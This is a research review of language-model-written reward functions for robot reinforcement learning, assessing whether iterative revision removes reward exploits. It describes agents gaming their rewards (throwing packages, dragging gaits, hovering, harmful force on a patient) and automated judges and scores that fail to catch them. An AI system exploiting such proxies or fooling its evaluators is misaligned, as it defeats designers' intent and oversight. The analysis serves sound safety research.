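The sample is only 20 students, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if they had no preference. They all compared the same two policies on a single task, so the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on other tasks or with other policies.

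As with the squat jumps, whether the faster policy behaved incorrectly depends on how the task is stated. The study suggests that these viewers cared more about something other than speed, but the instruction specified only speed, so the result is not evidence of an exploit.

### Is a good score as hard to write as a good reward?

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) criticizes Eureka's reliance on a task score as a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", because anyone who could write a good score could arguably write a good reward just as easily. If so, loops like Eureka's work only on tasks where people least need help writing a reward.

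One reply is that judging an outcome is often easier than guiding an agent towards it. A score only has to rank finished policies, while a reward has to distinguish better from worse behaviour at every step, even early in training, when the agent is far from succeeding. The cabinet score, for example, would be too sparse a reward to teach an untrained arm much.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a benchmark's success check can be a poor reward for training. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, agents trained directly on the success check succeeded 17% of the time on average. Agents trained on rewards from a version of Eureka that used GPT-5 succeeded 87% of the time.

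The same reply applies to the kettle task. Counting the balls in the bucket would score the task better than measuring the distance to the spout. The code would be short, and a robot hand trained on that score would learn almost nothing about how to grip a kettle. The kettle's score is weak because its designers chose a convenient measurement when a better one was available. The door tasks need only corrected descriptions and, in one case, perhaps a reversed inequality.

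The humanoid is a harder case because a formula for natural running would need terms for posture, balance and the rhythm of the legs, much the same terms as a good reward. The objection is therefore strong here against any score written as code. But people can recognise a good gait without being able to define one, and Hazra and colleagues build their system on that ability.

### Asking people to choose

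REvolve, a system by Hazra and colleagues, replaces the task score with human preferences. They tested it on driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips and pick the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was good and what needs improvement, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a reward function.

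The system converts the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A, rated σ_A, meets policy B, rated σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

and A's new rating is

σ_A + 32 × (result − E_A)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating a highly rated policy therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Ten people judge 20 pairs each per round, so a search of seven rounds takes 1,400 judgements.

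REvolve also searches differently from Eureka. It maintains a varied population of rewards and sometimes has GPT-4 combine two of them, whereas Eureka revises only the latest winner. To separate this change from the effect of human feedback, Hazra and colleagues ran both searches with and without people. The versions without people used a hand-written score and training statistics. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies:

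| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a hand-written score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a hand-written score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback led to moderate improvements in every case. By the Elo formula, evaluators would prefer the human-feedback policies to the score-based ones in 57% to 60% of comparisons for REvolve and 61% to 67% for Eureka. Each search ran with only two random seeds. The human-feedback versions received both ratings and comments, so the results don't show whether better selection or better advice caused the improvement.

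REvolve's policies developed with human feedback also did better on the hand-written scores, whereas human comments made the robot slower in Eureka's humanoid study. This is possibly because REvolve's humanoid score rewards staying upright as well as moving fast, so it may be closer to what viewers want. Hazra and colleagues also rely on these scores for much of their evidence, although they object that good ones are hard to write.

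The driving score looks like a poor measure in one test. Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on their best rewards in heavier traffic, where a full episode lasts 1,000 steps and a collision or speeding ends it early. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75. REvolve's policy lasted 135 steps on average but scored 0.68, about 90% of the human driver's score.

The new proxy in REvolve is how much people like a half-minute clip. Viewers cannot see the forces on a robot's joints, and they will miss a rare collision that happens outside the clip. A policy can also look better from one camera angle than from another, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to be grasping an object. The ratings are also relative, so the best of 16 driving policies gets a high rating even if all 16 drive badly.

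### Letting the language model write the score

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, select rewards without a person or a hand-written score. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the objective. A language model proposes a metric for success, writes code that computes it from the recorded observations and actions, and writes a second function that ranks the candidate rewards. The system repeats this to produce three "analysers". In each round, each analyser votes for one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins.

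Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They judged the results with metrics they had written themselves, and also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used these metrics during the search. For three of the tasks, the table gives each method's average over ten runs, with its best run in brackets. Higher scores are better.

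| Task and metric | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human-written metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 (7.82) | 5.30 (8.07) | 7.01 (7.49) |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 (5.90) | 4.46 (5.42) | 4.53 (5.14) |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) | 0.16 (0.54) |

For the humanoid and the cabinet, the metrics the model wrote guided the search about as well as the human-written ones. For the four-legged Ant, the average run was much better with the human-written metric.

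LEARN-Opt's average run was worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. Its good results come from the best of ten runs, selected using the human-written metric. A designer with no metric would need another way to choose among the ten.

These results also cannot show whether the model's metrics capture a designer's intentions better than human-written ones, because runs that selected for the human-written metric had an advantage when they were scored on it. For the humanoid, that metric is forward speed, which did not track viewers' judgments in Eureka's study.

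Even people write different scores for the same task description. For balancing a pole on a cart, Eureka's score is how long the pole stays up, while Cardenoso and Caarls use the average squared angle of the pole. A pole that swayed widely but never fell would score perfectly on the first measure and poorly on the second.

LEARN-Opt's new proxy is the language model's interpretation of the task description. The same model writes the rewards and the metrics, so one misreading can affect both, much as a mistake in AnyTask's success check can spread to its reward. Voting among analysers reduces random errors but doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share. If three analysers each picked the better of two candidates 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would pick it 78% of the time.

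### Judging the behaviour from video

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent, or RDA, uses GPT-5, which can interpret images, to break the instruction into subtasks and write several candidate rewards. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from three episodes of each policy and gives every subtask a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. RDA carries forward the reward with the highest average mark, along with a description of what the robot did wrong.

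Lee and colleagues measured the final policies' success and alignment separately. Success is the benchmark's own check. Alignment is a rating by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, of how well a video follows the instruction, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They tested the 12 tabletop tasks and four longer tasks for a humanoid. They gave their version of Eureka the same language model, instructions and computing budget.

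| Method | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Eureka's success rate and alignment differed most in a humanoid task where the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time but had an alignment of only 0.29, because the humanoid kicked or threw the package. RDA's policies always succeeded and had an alignment of 0.67. In a tabletop task where the robot had to stand a peg upright, both methods always succeeded, but Eureka's alignment was 0.46 and RDA's was 1.00. Eureka's success exceeded its alignment by more than 0.2 in only these two of the 16 tasks.

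The package task's success check makes throwing easy to reward. It ignores height and ends the episode as soon as the package is within 0.1 of the destination horizontally, so a package flying over the destination would pass wherever it was going to land.

The benchmark had no written instructions for the humanoid tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. Their package instruction requires contact, which the existing success check was not designed to measure. Some of the gap between success and alignment therefore comes from requirements they added. Still, anyone who uses an existing score with a new instruction would face the same problem.

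RDA's search on the package task shows how a success score can stop being useful. The policy reached full success within the first two rounds, while alignment was still 0.30 and the humanoid was moving the box by leaning its torso against it. Because success was already at its maximum, that score alone could not have favored a better way of pushing. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact in the images and changed the code so that the reward for moving the box was proportional to the contact of both hands. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to nearly 0.7.

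The revised code still measures contact by each hand's distance from a point on the back of the box, so two hands hovering 10 cm behind that point would count as about 60% of full contact. Someone would have to watch the robot to tell whether it was touching the box.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a task where a robot arm plugs in a charger. Average alignment was 0.31 for Eureka and 0.35 when each round continued training from the previous round's best policy. Adding image analysis raised it to 0.82, and the full system reached 0.84. Most of the improvement therefore came from the image analysis, which gave the model information about what the robot did.

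But the video judge is a new proxy, and one result casts doubt on it. On a task where the humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into the hoop, RDA's policies never succeeded, yet their alignment was a perfect 1.00, even though the top mark in the rating prompt is meant only for videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues report that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it. Eureka's policies succeeded a third of the time and had an alignment of 0.50. Without the basketball task, RDA's lead in average alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

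Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings so that GPT-5 would not grade its own work. But a system that selects rewards with one vision model still has an advantage when another vision model judges the results, particularly if the two make similar mistakes. The study does not compare the ratings with human ones, so how often people would agree with them is unknown.

The judge inside the loop, GPT-5, also depends on the reward. It receives the images, the reward code and the value of each reward term, and is prompted to use those values when deciding whether a subtask succeeded. In the package example, it cites the value of the hand-contact term as evidence about hand contact. If that term were wrong, it could mislead both the policy and the judge. A judge that saw only the images would have less detail, but it would not inherit the reward's mistakes.

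## Experiments on whether revision removes exploits

Grid worlds are good for testing revision because success is easy to check. In DoorKey, an agent either reaches the goal or it doesn't, so an agent that nearly always succeeds is unlikely to be exploiting its reward. The largest controlled test of revision discussed here, by Wang and colleagues, mainly uses tasks like this.

### Revision in grid worlds

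Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO in 13 environments: nine grid worlds, two tasks where an arm reaches for a target, and two simulated runners. Most conditions used 10 random seeds, each with its own generated reward. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the code. In the grid worlds, the loop worked as follows:

1. Haiku writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and the system measures the success rate and the average return.
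3. If the success rate is at least 95%, the loop stops. Otherwise, a script checks the two numbers against fixed thresholds and may add a warning to the next prompt.
4. Haiku receives the old code, the two numbers, any warning and a fixed list of common failures, and rewrites the function.
5. After at most three rewrites, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes on the latest version.

The script warns of reward hacking when the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. When both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward terms may be too weak. The fixed list contains instructions for the model not to give bonuses at every step, confuse the action numbers or make bonuses too small.

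Unlike Eureka, this loop doesn't keep the best version. If no version reaches 95%, the final agent trains on the third rewrite even if an earlier version did well, and no agent has tried that rewrite before.

The table gives average success rates for six of the grid worlds. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in one room and use it to open another. In LavaGap, it has to cross a strip of lava through a gap.

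| Task | No generated reward | One-shot | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% |

The improvements over one-shot rewards in DoorKey and KeyCorridor remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The revised rewards had a higher average in eight of the 13 environments and a lower average in the other five, though many of the differences were small. In LavaGap and FourRooms, revision undid only part of the damage done by the generated rewards.

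Success rates in the ten one-shot DoorKey runs had a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the largest possible given their average, so most agents succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever. Roughly four in ten failed, and exploits can account for at most those failures. With revision, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, which means that no run can have had a success rate below about 89%, so the final agents were hardly using any exploits. The success rates are not enough to tell how many of the original failures were exploits, such as walking in circles, and how many were agents that had not learned the task.

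Wang and colleagues show one DoorKey revision in detail. It starts from the function described earlier, which gave a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key.

| Version | Main changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Pays for holding the key | 29% |
| First rewrite | Removes that bonus and rewards reaching a new furthest column | 67% |
| Second rewrite | Raises the milestone bonuses and adds more exploration bonuses | 78% |
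| Third rewrite | Removes the continuing exploration bonuses and penalizes long periods without movement | 99% |

The success rate rose after the second rewrite, even though that rewrite brought back continuing bonuses, which the first had removed, despite the warning against them in the fixed list. The last figure comes from 3,000 episodes of training and the others from 500, so part of the final rise may be due to longer training rather than the third rewrite.

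### What produced the improvement

The revised rewards had several advantages over the one-shot rewards. The language model had more attempts, the agents had more training in total, and the prompts contained warnings that the one-shot prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate these:

| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot reward, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
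| Best of three one-shot rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised from numbers alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised from numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised from numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training did nothing for DoorKey. It may have helped in KeyCorridor, but still left the one-shot rewards well behind the revised ones.

Revising from numbers alone did much worse than the full method. In this control, Haiku was given the success rate and average return and asked for an improved function, but was not told what might be wrong. In KeyCorridor, the resulting agents did no better than agents with no generated reward. They also had a lower average than agents trained on one-shot rewards, so rewriting the code this way may have made it worse, although ten runs with such large variation are too few to tell.

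The return and success rate together can reveal an exploit. An agent that walks in circles has a high return and a low success rate, which is the combination that triggers the reward hacking warning. Haiku apparently made less use of this pattern when nobody had named the failure. Eureka gives richer feedback, including the value of every reward term, so the result does not show that numerical feedback in general is useless.

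Adding the fixed list closed about two-thirds of the gap between numbers alone and the full method in DoorKey, and nearly four-fifths in KeyCorridor. The improvement over numbers alone was statistically clear only in KeyCorridor. The warnings about each particular run may have helped further, but the remaining differences were too uncertain to tell. In DoorKey, almost all of the remaining difference comes from one seed, where the agent succeeded 1% of the time with the list alone and 100% with the warnings. The other nine runs with the list averaged about 97% success.

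Naming a likely failure therefore seems to matter more than detecting it in the current run. But the list reflects an audit of how generated rewards had failed in these environments, and its first item rules out the kind of bonus that made an agent walk in circles. This advantage may not carry over to new tasks, because someone starting on an unfamiliar robot would have no such audit.

Choosing the best of three independent drafts worked almost as well as revision in DoorKey and equally well in UnlockPickup. In KeyCorridor, selection averaged 27 points lower than revision, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selection can avoid an exploitable reward without anyone diagnosing the flaw, if at least one draft is sound and the success measure can identify that draft.

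Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidate rewards that GPT-5 wrote in each round on their package-pushing and charger tasks. With one candidate per round, the average success rate was 20% and the average alignment rating was 0.46. With eight, they were 100% and 0.84. Feedback from images was available in both cases, so revising one candidate per round was much less reliable than revising and selecting among several.

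### Warning the model before it writes

If a list of known failures helps during revision, it might help just as much in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with a first prompt that fully described the interface and included checks for repeated bonuses, misused actions and weak terms. They gave it to Haiku and two larger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. To isolate the effect of revision, they trained two agents for each seed, one on the first draft and the other on the revised version of that draft.

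| Model | Task | First draft | After revision | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

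None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for six tests. The lack of significance is weak evidence against revision, because five of the six averages rose and some success rates varied by about 40 points between seeds.

The result for Opus 5 in KeyCorridor shows how little ten seeds can establish. Revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. If each of the four differences were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance of all four being gains or all four being losses would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with four differences, so the result could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even before the correction.

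The fuller prompt seems to have helped Haiku about as much as revision did. First drafts from the fuller prompt averaged 79.2% in DoorKey and 52.1% in KeyCorridor, compared with 58.3% and 31.2% from the basic prompt, a gain of about 21 points in each. Wang and colleagues did not test those gains directly, and the fuller prompt both added warnings and described the interface better. But warning a model beforehand may prevent many of the failures that revision would have to repair.

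The comparison also casts doubt on the size of the main KeyCorridor result. Revision with Haiku reached 86.7% in the main experiment but 46.5% with the fuller prompt. A separate five-seed rerun of the original method reached 55.2%. Removing the text descriptions of events, such as "opened door", from the interface and the prompt gave an average of 86.8%. The researchers suggest that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific conditions, but results varied so much between runs that chance could explain much of the difference.

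A final control combined revision with selection. Haiku wrote two drafts from the fuller prompt, then revised the better one twice, using numbers but no warnings about the particular run. The final agent trained on the best of the four functions. The control had the same limits on model calls and training episodes as the diagnostic loop. It averaged 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic loop, but neither difference was statistically clear.

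### Revising the sliding-puck reward

A student project tested revision on FetchSlide, the sliding-puck task, starting from the one-shot reward discussed earlier, which had no success bonus. In a Eureka-style loop, GPT-4o revised its rewards based on training results. The students did the same for FetchPickAndPlace, where the arm carries an object to a target, and tested each policy on 100 episodes.

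| Task | Success, one-shot | Success, revised | Correlation, one-shot | Correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchSlide | 14% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| FetchPickAndPlace | 37% | 52% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

For FetchSlide, the correlation between an episode's return and whether the episode succeeded rose from 0.28 to 0.87, so a high return was a much better sign of success after revision. One would expect this if the revised reward distinguished hits from near misses more sharply.

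But correlation doesn't measure exploitation directly. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes succeed with a return of 100 each, and in the other 90 the robot hovers near the object for a return of 90 each. The correlation is 1, because all successes have the same return and all failures have the same lower return. Yet the robot gets 90% of the full return by hovering. In the same project, a reward with added penalties for rough motion had a correlation of 0.99 and a success rate of 3%.

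A low correlation can also arise without an exploit. The one-shot FetchSlide reward penalizes distance from the target at every step, so an episode with a distant target has a lower return than one with a nearby target, even if the robot succeeds in both. Such differences between episodes may partly explain why the original correlation was only 0.28.

The experiment covered only two tasks, and the loop selected the best-performing reward, so the gains reflect both rewriting and selection. The improvement in FetchPickAndPlace is only about twice the sampling error expected from 100 test episodes, and that error doesn't include variation between training runs. In FetchSlide, the revised reward made the robot succeed more often, but the share of steps with abrupt changes of action also rose, from 8.8% to 14.3%.

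### Five rewards for one humanoid

Ma and colleagues print the full exchange between GPT-4 and a person that produced the humanoid running gait most viewers preferred. It shows what happens when a revision solves one problem and creates another, which averages don't show.

| Round | Change to the reward | The person's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed, with penalties for energy use, strained joints and falling | It moves in squat jumps |
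| 2 | Adds terms for alternating legs, feet off the ground and an upright torso | The legs alternate, but the torso is very low, like a duck walk |
| 3 | Penalizes a low torso, rewards height and doubles the weight on being upright | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | Adds penalties for unequal leg use and fast rotation | The code has lost the penalty for a low torso |
| 5 | Restores the penalty for a low torso | None |

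Each of the first two comments fixed the problem it described, but the next policy moved badly in a new way. The code helps explain why. The upright term in round 2 measures torso tilt, and a humanoid can crouch with its torso vertical. The reward did not depend on height until round 3.

The term for alternating legs has a similar gap. It takes two numbers from the simulator's list of observations, which GPT-4 treats as the positions of the two legs, and rewards the difference between them:

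leg term = |a − b|

This term rewards the humanoid for having its legs in different positions at a given moment, whether or not they ever swap. A humanoid that always holds one leg forward can earn as much reward as one that alternates. The term was therefore compatible with both the duck walk, in which the legs did alternate, and hopping on one foot.

GPT-4's response to the hopping in round 4 did not close the loophole. The new code kept the leg term and subtracted |a + b − 1|, which GPT-4 described as a penalty for using the legs unequally. That penalty is zero when a stays at 0.9 and b at 0.1, and also when both are 0.5. The two terms together give a reward of 0.8 at every step in the first case and nothing in the second, so a fixed, lopsided posture can still score well.

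The penalty for leaving the ground contains a programming error. The simulator trains many copies of the humanoid at once, and the reward function should return a separate value for each copy. The line that counts raised feet adds them up across all the copies and subtracts the same total from every one:

penalty for each robot = number of raised feet among all robots

A robot that jumps therefore receives the same penalty at that moment as one with both feet on the ground. Its jump adds to the total, but so does every other robot's, so the learning algorithm gets only a very noisy signal about which actions to avoid. GPT-4's comment in the code describes a penalty for having both feet off the ground, but the code counts each raised foot separately, so an ordinary running step would also add to the total.

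The error may have had little effect, because the count of raised feet may have stayed near zero. If raised feet across all the copies had taken hundreds of points from each robot per step, falling over at once would have scored better, since a fall replaces the whole reward with a fixed penalty and ends the episode. But the humanoid learned to walk. The count may have stayed low because the two observations the code checks do not measure foot contact. The code identifies them only by their position in the list, and the printed dialogue does not confirm what they contain. Either way, the penalty for raised feet stayed the same in all the later rounds, and none of the person's comments mentioned it.

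In round 4, GPT-4 undid an earlier revision. It rewrote the whole function to deal with hopping and left out both the penalty for a low torso and the reward for height. The person's comment refers to the code, so someone must have read it or compared the versions. In round 5, GPT-4 restored only the penalty, the one omission the person had mentioned. The dialogue is a single example, but it shows that a good final gait can come from code that still has several faults.

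### Keeping a record of earlier fixes

Some newer systems reduce the chance of losing a fix. Lee and colleagues prompt the model to make one modification aimed at the main failures, which should leave more of the previous code intact, although they also allow a complete rewrite if every subtask is failing.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) stores every attempt in a tree. Each entry contains the reward code, the trained policy, the training statistics, the intended change and a description of what the robot did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model writes the description from videos. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plan the next attempt. One proposes a change, one criticises it using past attempts, and one decides which earlier reward to build on. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, the search can return to an older version.

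They tested the system on seven locomotion tasks, including several specific gaits for four-legged robots. They give the example of a robot told to trot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs, earning the reward for forward motion without trotting. To measure what the record and the videos contributed, they removed them from the search on three of the tasks:

| Version | Average video rating, out of 5 | Average gait accuracy |
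|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.98 | 51% |
| Without the record of past attempts | 2.80 | 11% |
| Without the record or the videos | 1.84 | 2% |

Gait accuracy comes from the simulator's measurements of foot contact and movement. Both measures fell sharply without the record, as one would expect if revisions kept losing earlier progress. But the record also gives the models more information of every kind, including a running summary of lessons, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from lost fixes. Sadikoglu and colleagues report the variation between test runs of each selected policy, but not the variation between repeated searches, which could be large. They also didn't test a version with the record but without the videos.

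### What each experiment could detect

None of these experiments counts exploits before and after revision by examining the behaviour of many policies. Each measures something related:

| Experiment | What it measured | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, Wang and colleagues | Whether agents completed the task | Why the failed agents failed |
| FetchSlide and FetchPickAndPlace | Success, and its correlation with return | Failures that earn nearly as much as success |
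| Humanoid dialogue, Ma and colleagues | One person's view of each policy | How often the same faults occur elsewhere |
| Tabletop and humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues | Success, and video ratings by a language model | Behaviour that the rating model misjudges |
| Robot gaits, Sadikoglu and colleagues | Gait accuracy, video ratings and some human preferences | Whether a poor gait came from an exploit or from unfinished learning |

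The two 2026 studies that use video come closest to testing whether revision removes exploits. In the package task described earlier, the video rating kept rising after the success rate had reached its maximum. This is good evidence that revision can fix bad behaviour that doesn't lower a success score. But the evidence comes from one task, and the final rating of nearly 0.7 could mean either that a few policies still misbehaved badly or that all of them misbehaved slightly.

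Video ratings can also be high when a policy's gait is wrong. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared their system with LAPP, a method that trains policies on a language model's preferences. LAPP's trotting policy had a gait accuracy of 0%, yet three video models gave it an average rating of 3.94 out of 5. They conclude that such ratings alone can't establish correct leg coordination.

A direct test would train policies on each first draft and its revision, then have people classify the failures without knowing which version produced them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the exploit rate from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 independently trained policies in each group, far more than these experiments trained. Wang and colleagues usually had 10 per condition in each environment.

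## The argument that selection favours subtler exploits

None of these studies ran a test that large, so the claim that revision leaves hidden exploits behind rests mainly on an argument about selection.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Candidate rewards differ in their flaws.
2. The loop has only two sources of information about a candidate, its task score and its training statistics.
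3. If a flaw lowers the score, the reward tends to lose, or the language model rewrites it.
4. If a flaw leaves the score unchanged or raises it, the reward can win, and later versions can inherit the flaw.

After several rounds, the flaws still in the code should therefore be mostly ones that do not lower the score.

There is good evidence that candidate rewards differ in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published reward-design methods in one framework. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

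Some evidence also suggests that reward code inherits flaws from earlier rounds. The BIRD researchers think extra rounds bring diminishing returns because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A badly written term can then stay in the code while its weight changes.

Selection removes harmful flaws less reliably than the argument assumes, because the loop ranks whole functions rather than individual terms. A term that does some damage can survive if the rest of the function is good enough. For example, the humanoid's faulty penalty for raised feet stayed unchanged through four revisions.

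### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that revision removes only the exploits that lower the score. The strong conclusion is that the remaining exploits also become more common relative to sound rewards.

Suppose that out of 100 candidate rewards, 30 have an exploit that lowers the score, 10 have one that doesn't, and 60 are sound. If the loop discards the 30, the share of rewards with an exploit falls from 40% to 14%, and none of the 10 remaining exploits lowers the score. An engineer who examined only the remaining rewards might think that revision had made exploits subtler, when it had only removed the obvious ones.

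The strong conclusion requires an advantage. Let a be the number of times likelier a reward with a hidden exploit is to win than a sound one. Then

ratio of exploits to sound rewards after selection = a × ratio before

With a = 1, the ratio stays at 10 to 60. With a = 2, it becomes 20 to 60, and one winner in four has a hidden exploit.

The advantage exceeds 1 when the exploit scores better than honest attempts at the task, perhaps because it is easier to learn. DrEureka's dragging gait, for example, got a higher task score than the gait that worked on the real robot. But none of the studies discussed here estimates this advantage across many rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the similar question of which training pressures make a trait more common in language models, and notes that the arguments there are also mostly qualitative.

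The closest evidence on reward code comes from a small human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoids and rated how naturally they moved. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, including some that flailed wildly.

This supports the weak conclusion, because the score clearly did not filter out such movement. It provides little evidence about the strong one, because the raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. The low-scoring policies therefore moved unnaturally as well, and selection had almost no natural gaits to discard. The researchers hypothesise that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective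 or the feedback.

### Choosing the best of many

A simple model shows how much selection can favour error. Suppose each reward has a true value V, meaning how well its policy does what the designers want, and the task score is

S = V + E

where E is the error in the score. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The loop keeps the reward with the highest S.

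The highest of 80 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.43. The score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, so the winner's score is about 2.7. True value accounts for 80% of the variance in the score (1 out of 1.25) and the same share of the winner's lead.

| Candidates | Average true value of the winner | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
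| 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The last two rows correspond to one full Eureka run and the best of five runs. Ma and colleagues report the best of five for most of their results.

This table supports both defenders and critics of revision. In this model, the search improved the reward by 2.2 and inflated its score by only 0.5, and the winner is far better than a reward picked at random. But the winner's score is more misleading than a typical candidate's, and a larger search makes it more so.

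Part of the error is luck, which leads to no exploit. Eureka trains each candidate once and scores it by the highest value its policy reached during training. In the first ShadowHand round, for example, the recorded score was 9.29, while the last value listed was 8.83. If luck and lasting flaws contributed equally to the variance of E, each would account for about 0.27 of the winner's error. Retraining the final reward removes the advantage of one lucky run from the reported score, but a lasting flaw in the score inflates every run.

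The size of the error matters more than the number of candidates. In the model, the winner's true value is 2.43 times r, the correlation between score and true value, and the share of its lead that is real is r². The BIRD raters also judged how fully each policy completed its task, and the study reports how well their ratings matched the benchmark scores. If their ratings stood for true value, choosing the best of 80 would give:

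| Benchmark | Correlation r | True value of the winner | Share of its lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm at a table) | 0.78 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Assistax (robots that assist patients) | 0.36 | 0.9 | 13% |
| HumanoidBench (humanoids) | 0.26 | 0.6 | 7% |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the disagreement comes from the raters. People cannot accurately judge a humanoid's speed or the force of a robot's hand from a clip. But the score can also be wrong. On an Assistax task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy earned a high benchmark reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

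The balance can also change during a search. Suppose that by the last round all 16 candidates are competent, so the standard deviation of their true values is only 0.25, while that of the error is still 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring one then adds about 0.2 in true value and 0.8 in error. This is perhaps the best case for the strong conclusion, because once the real differences between candidates are small, the loop selects mainly on the flaws in its score. A ceiling on the score limits the effect, because policies that succeed every time get the same score.

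### Rare flaws with large effects

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, so the winner's true value keeps rising as the search grows. The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning a few candidates have errors far larger than the rest.

Suppose the score is exact for 99% of rewards, but the other 1% have a flaw that adds 10 to their score. Any flawed reward will beat every sound one, whatever its true value. There is a 15% chance of at least one flawed reward among 16 candidates and a 55% chance among 80. The winner's average true value is about 1.5 with 16 candidates and 1.2 with 80, so the larger search gives a worse result. If the errors follow a distribution with a heavier tail and no upper limit, the winner's true value falls back towards that of an average candidate as the search grows.

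These errors occur when search methods evaluate code automatically. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* is a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. It warns that the system may find inputs that make the scoring code return artificially high values, for example through rounding errors in extreme cases. It also warns that programs may ignore a constraint when the penalty for breaking it is smaller than the gain. The guide gives no figures for how often either happens.

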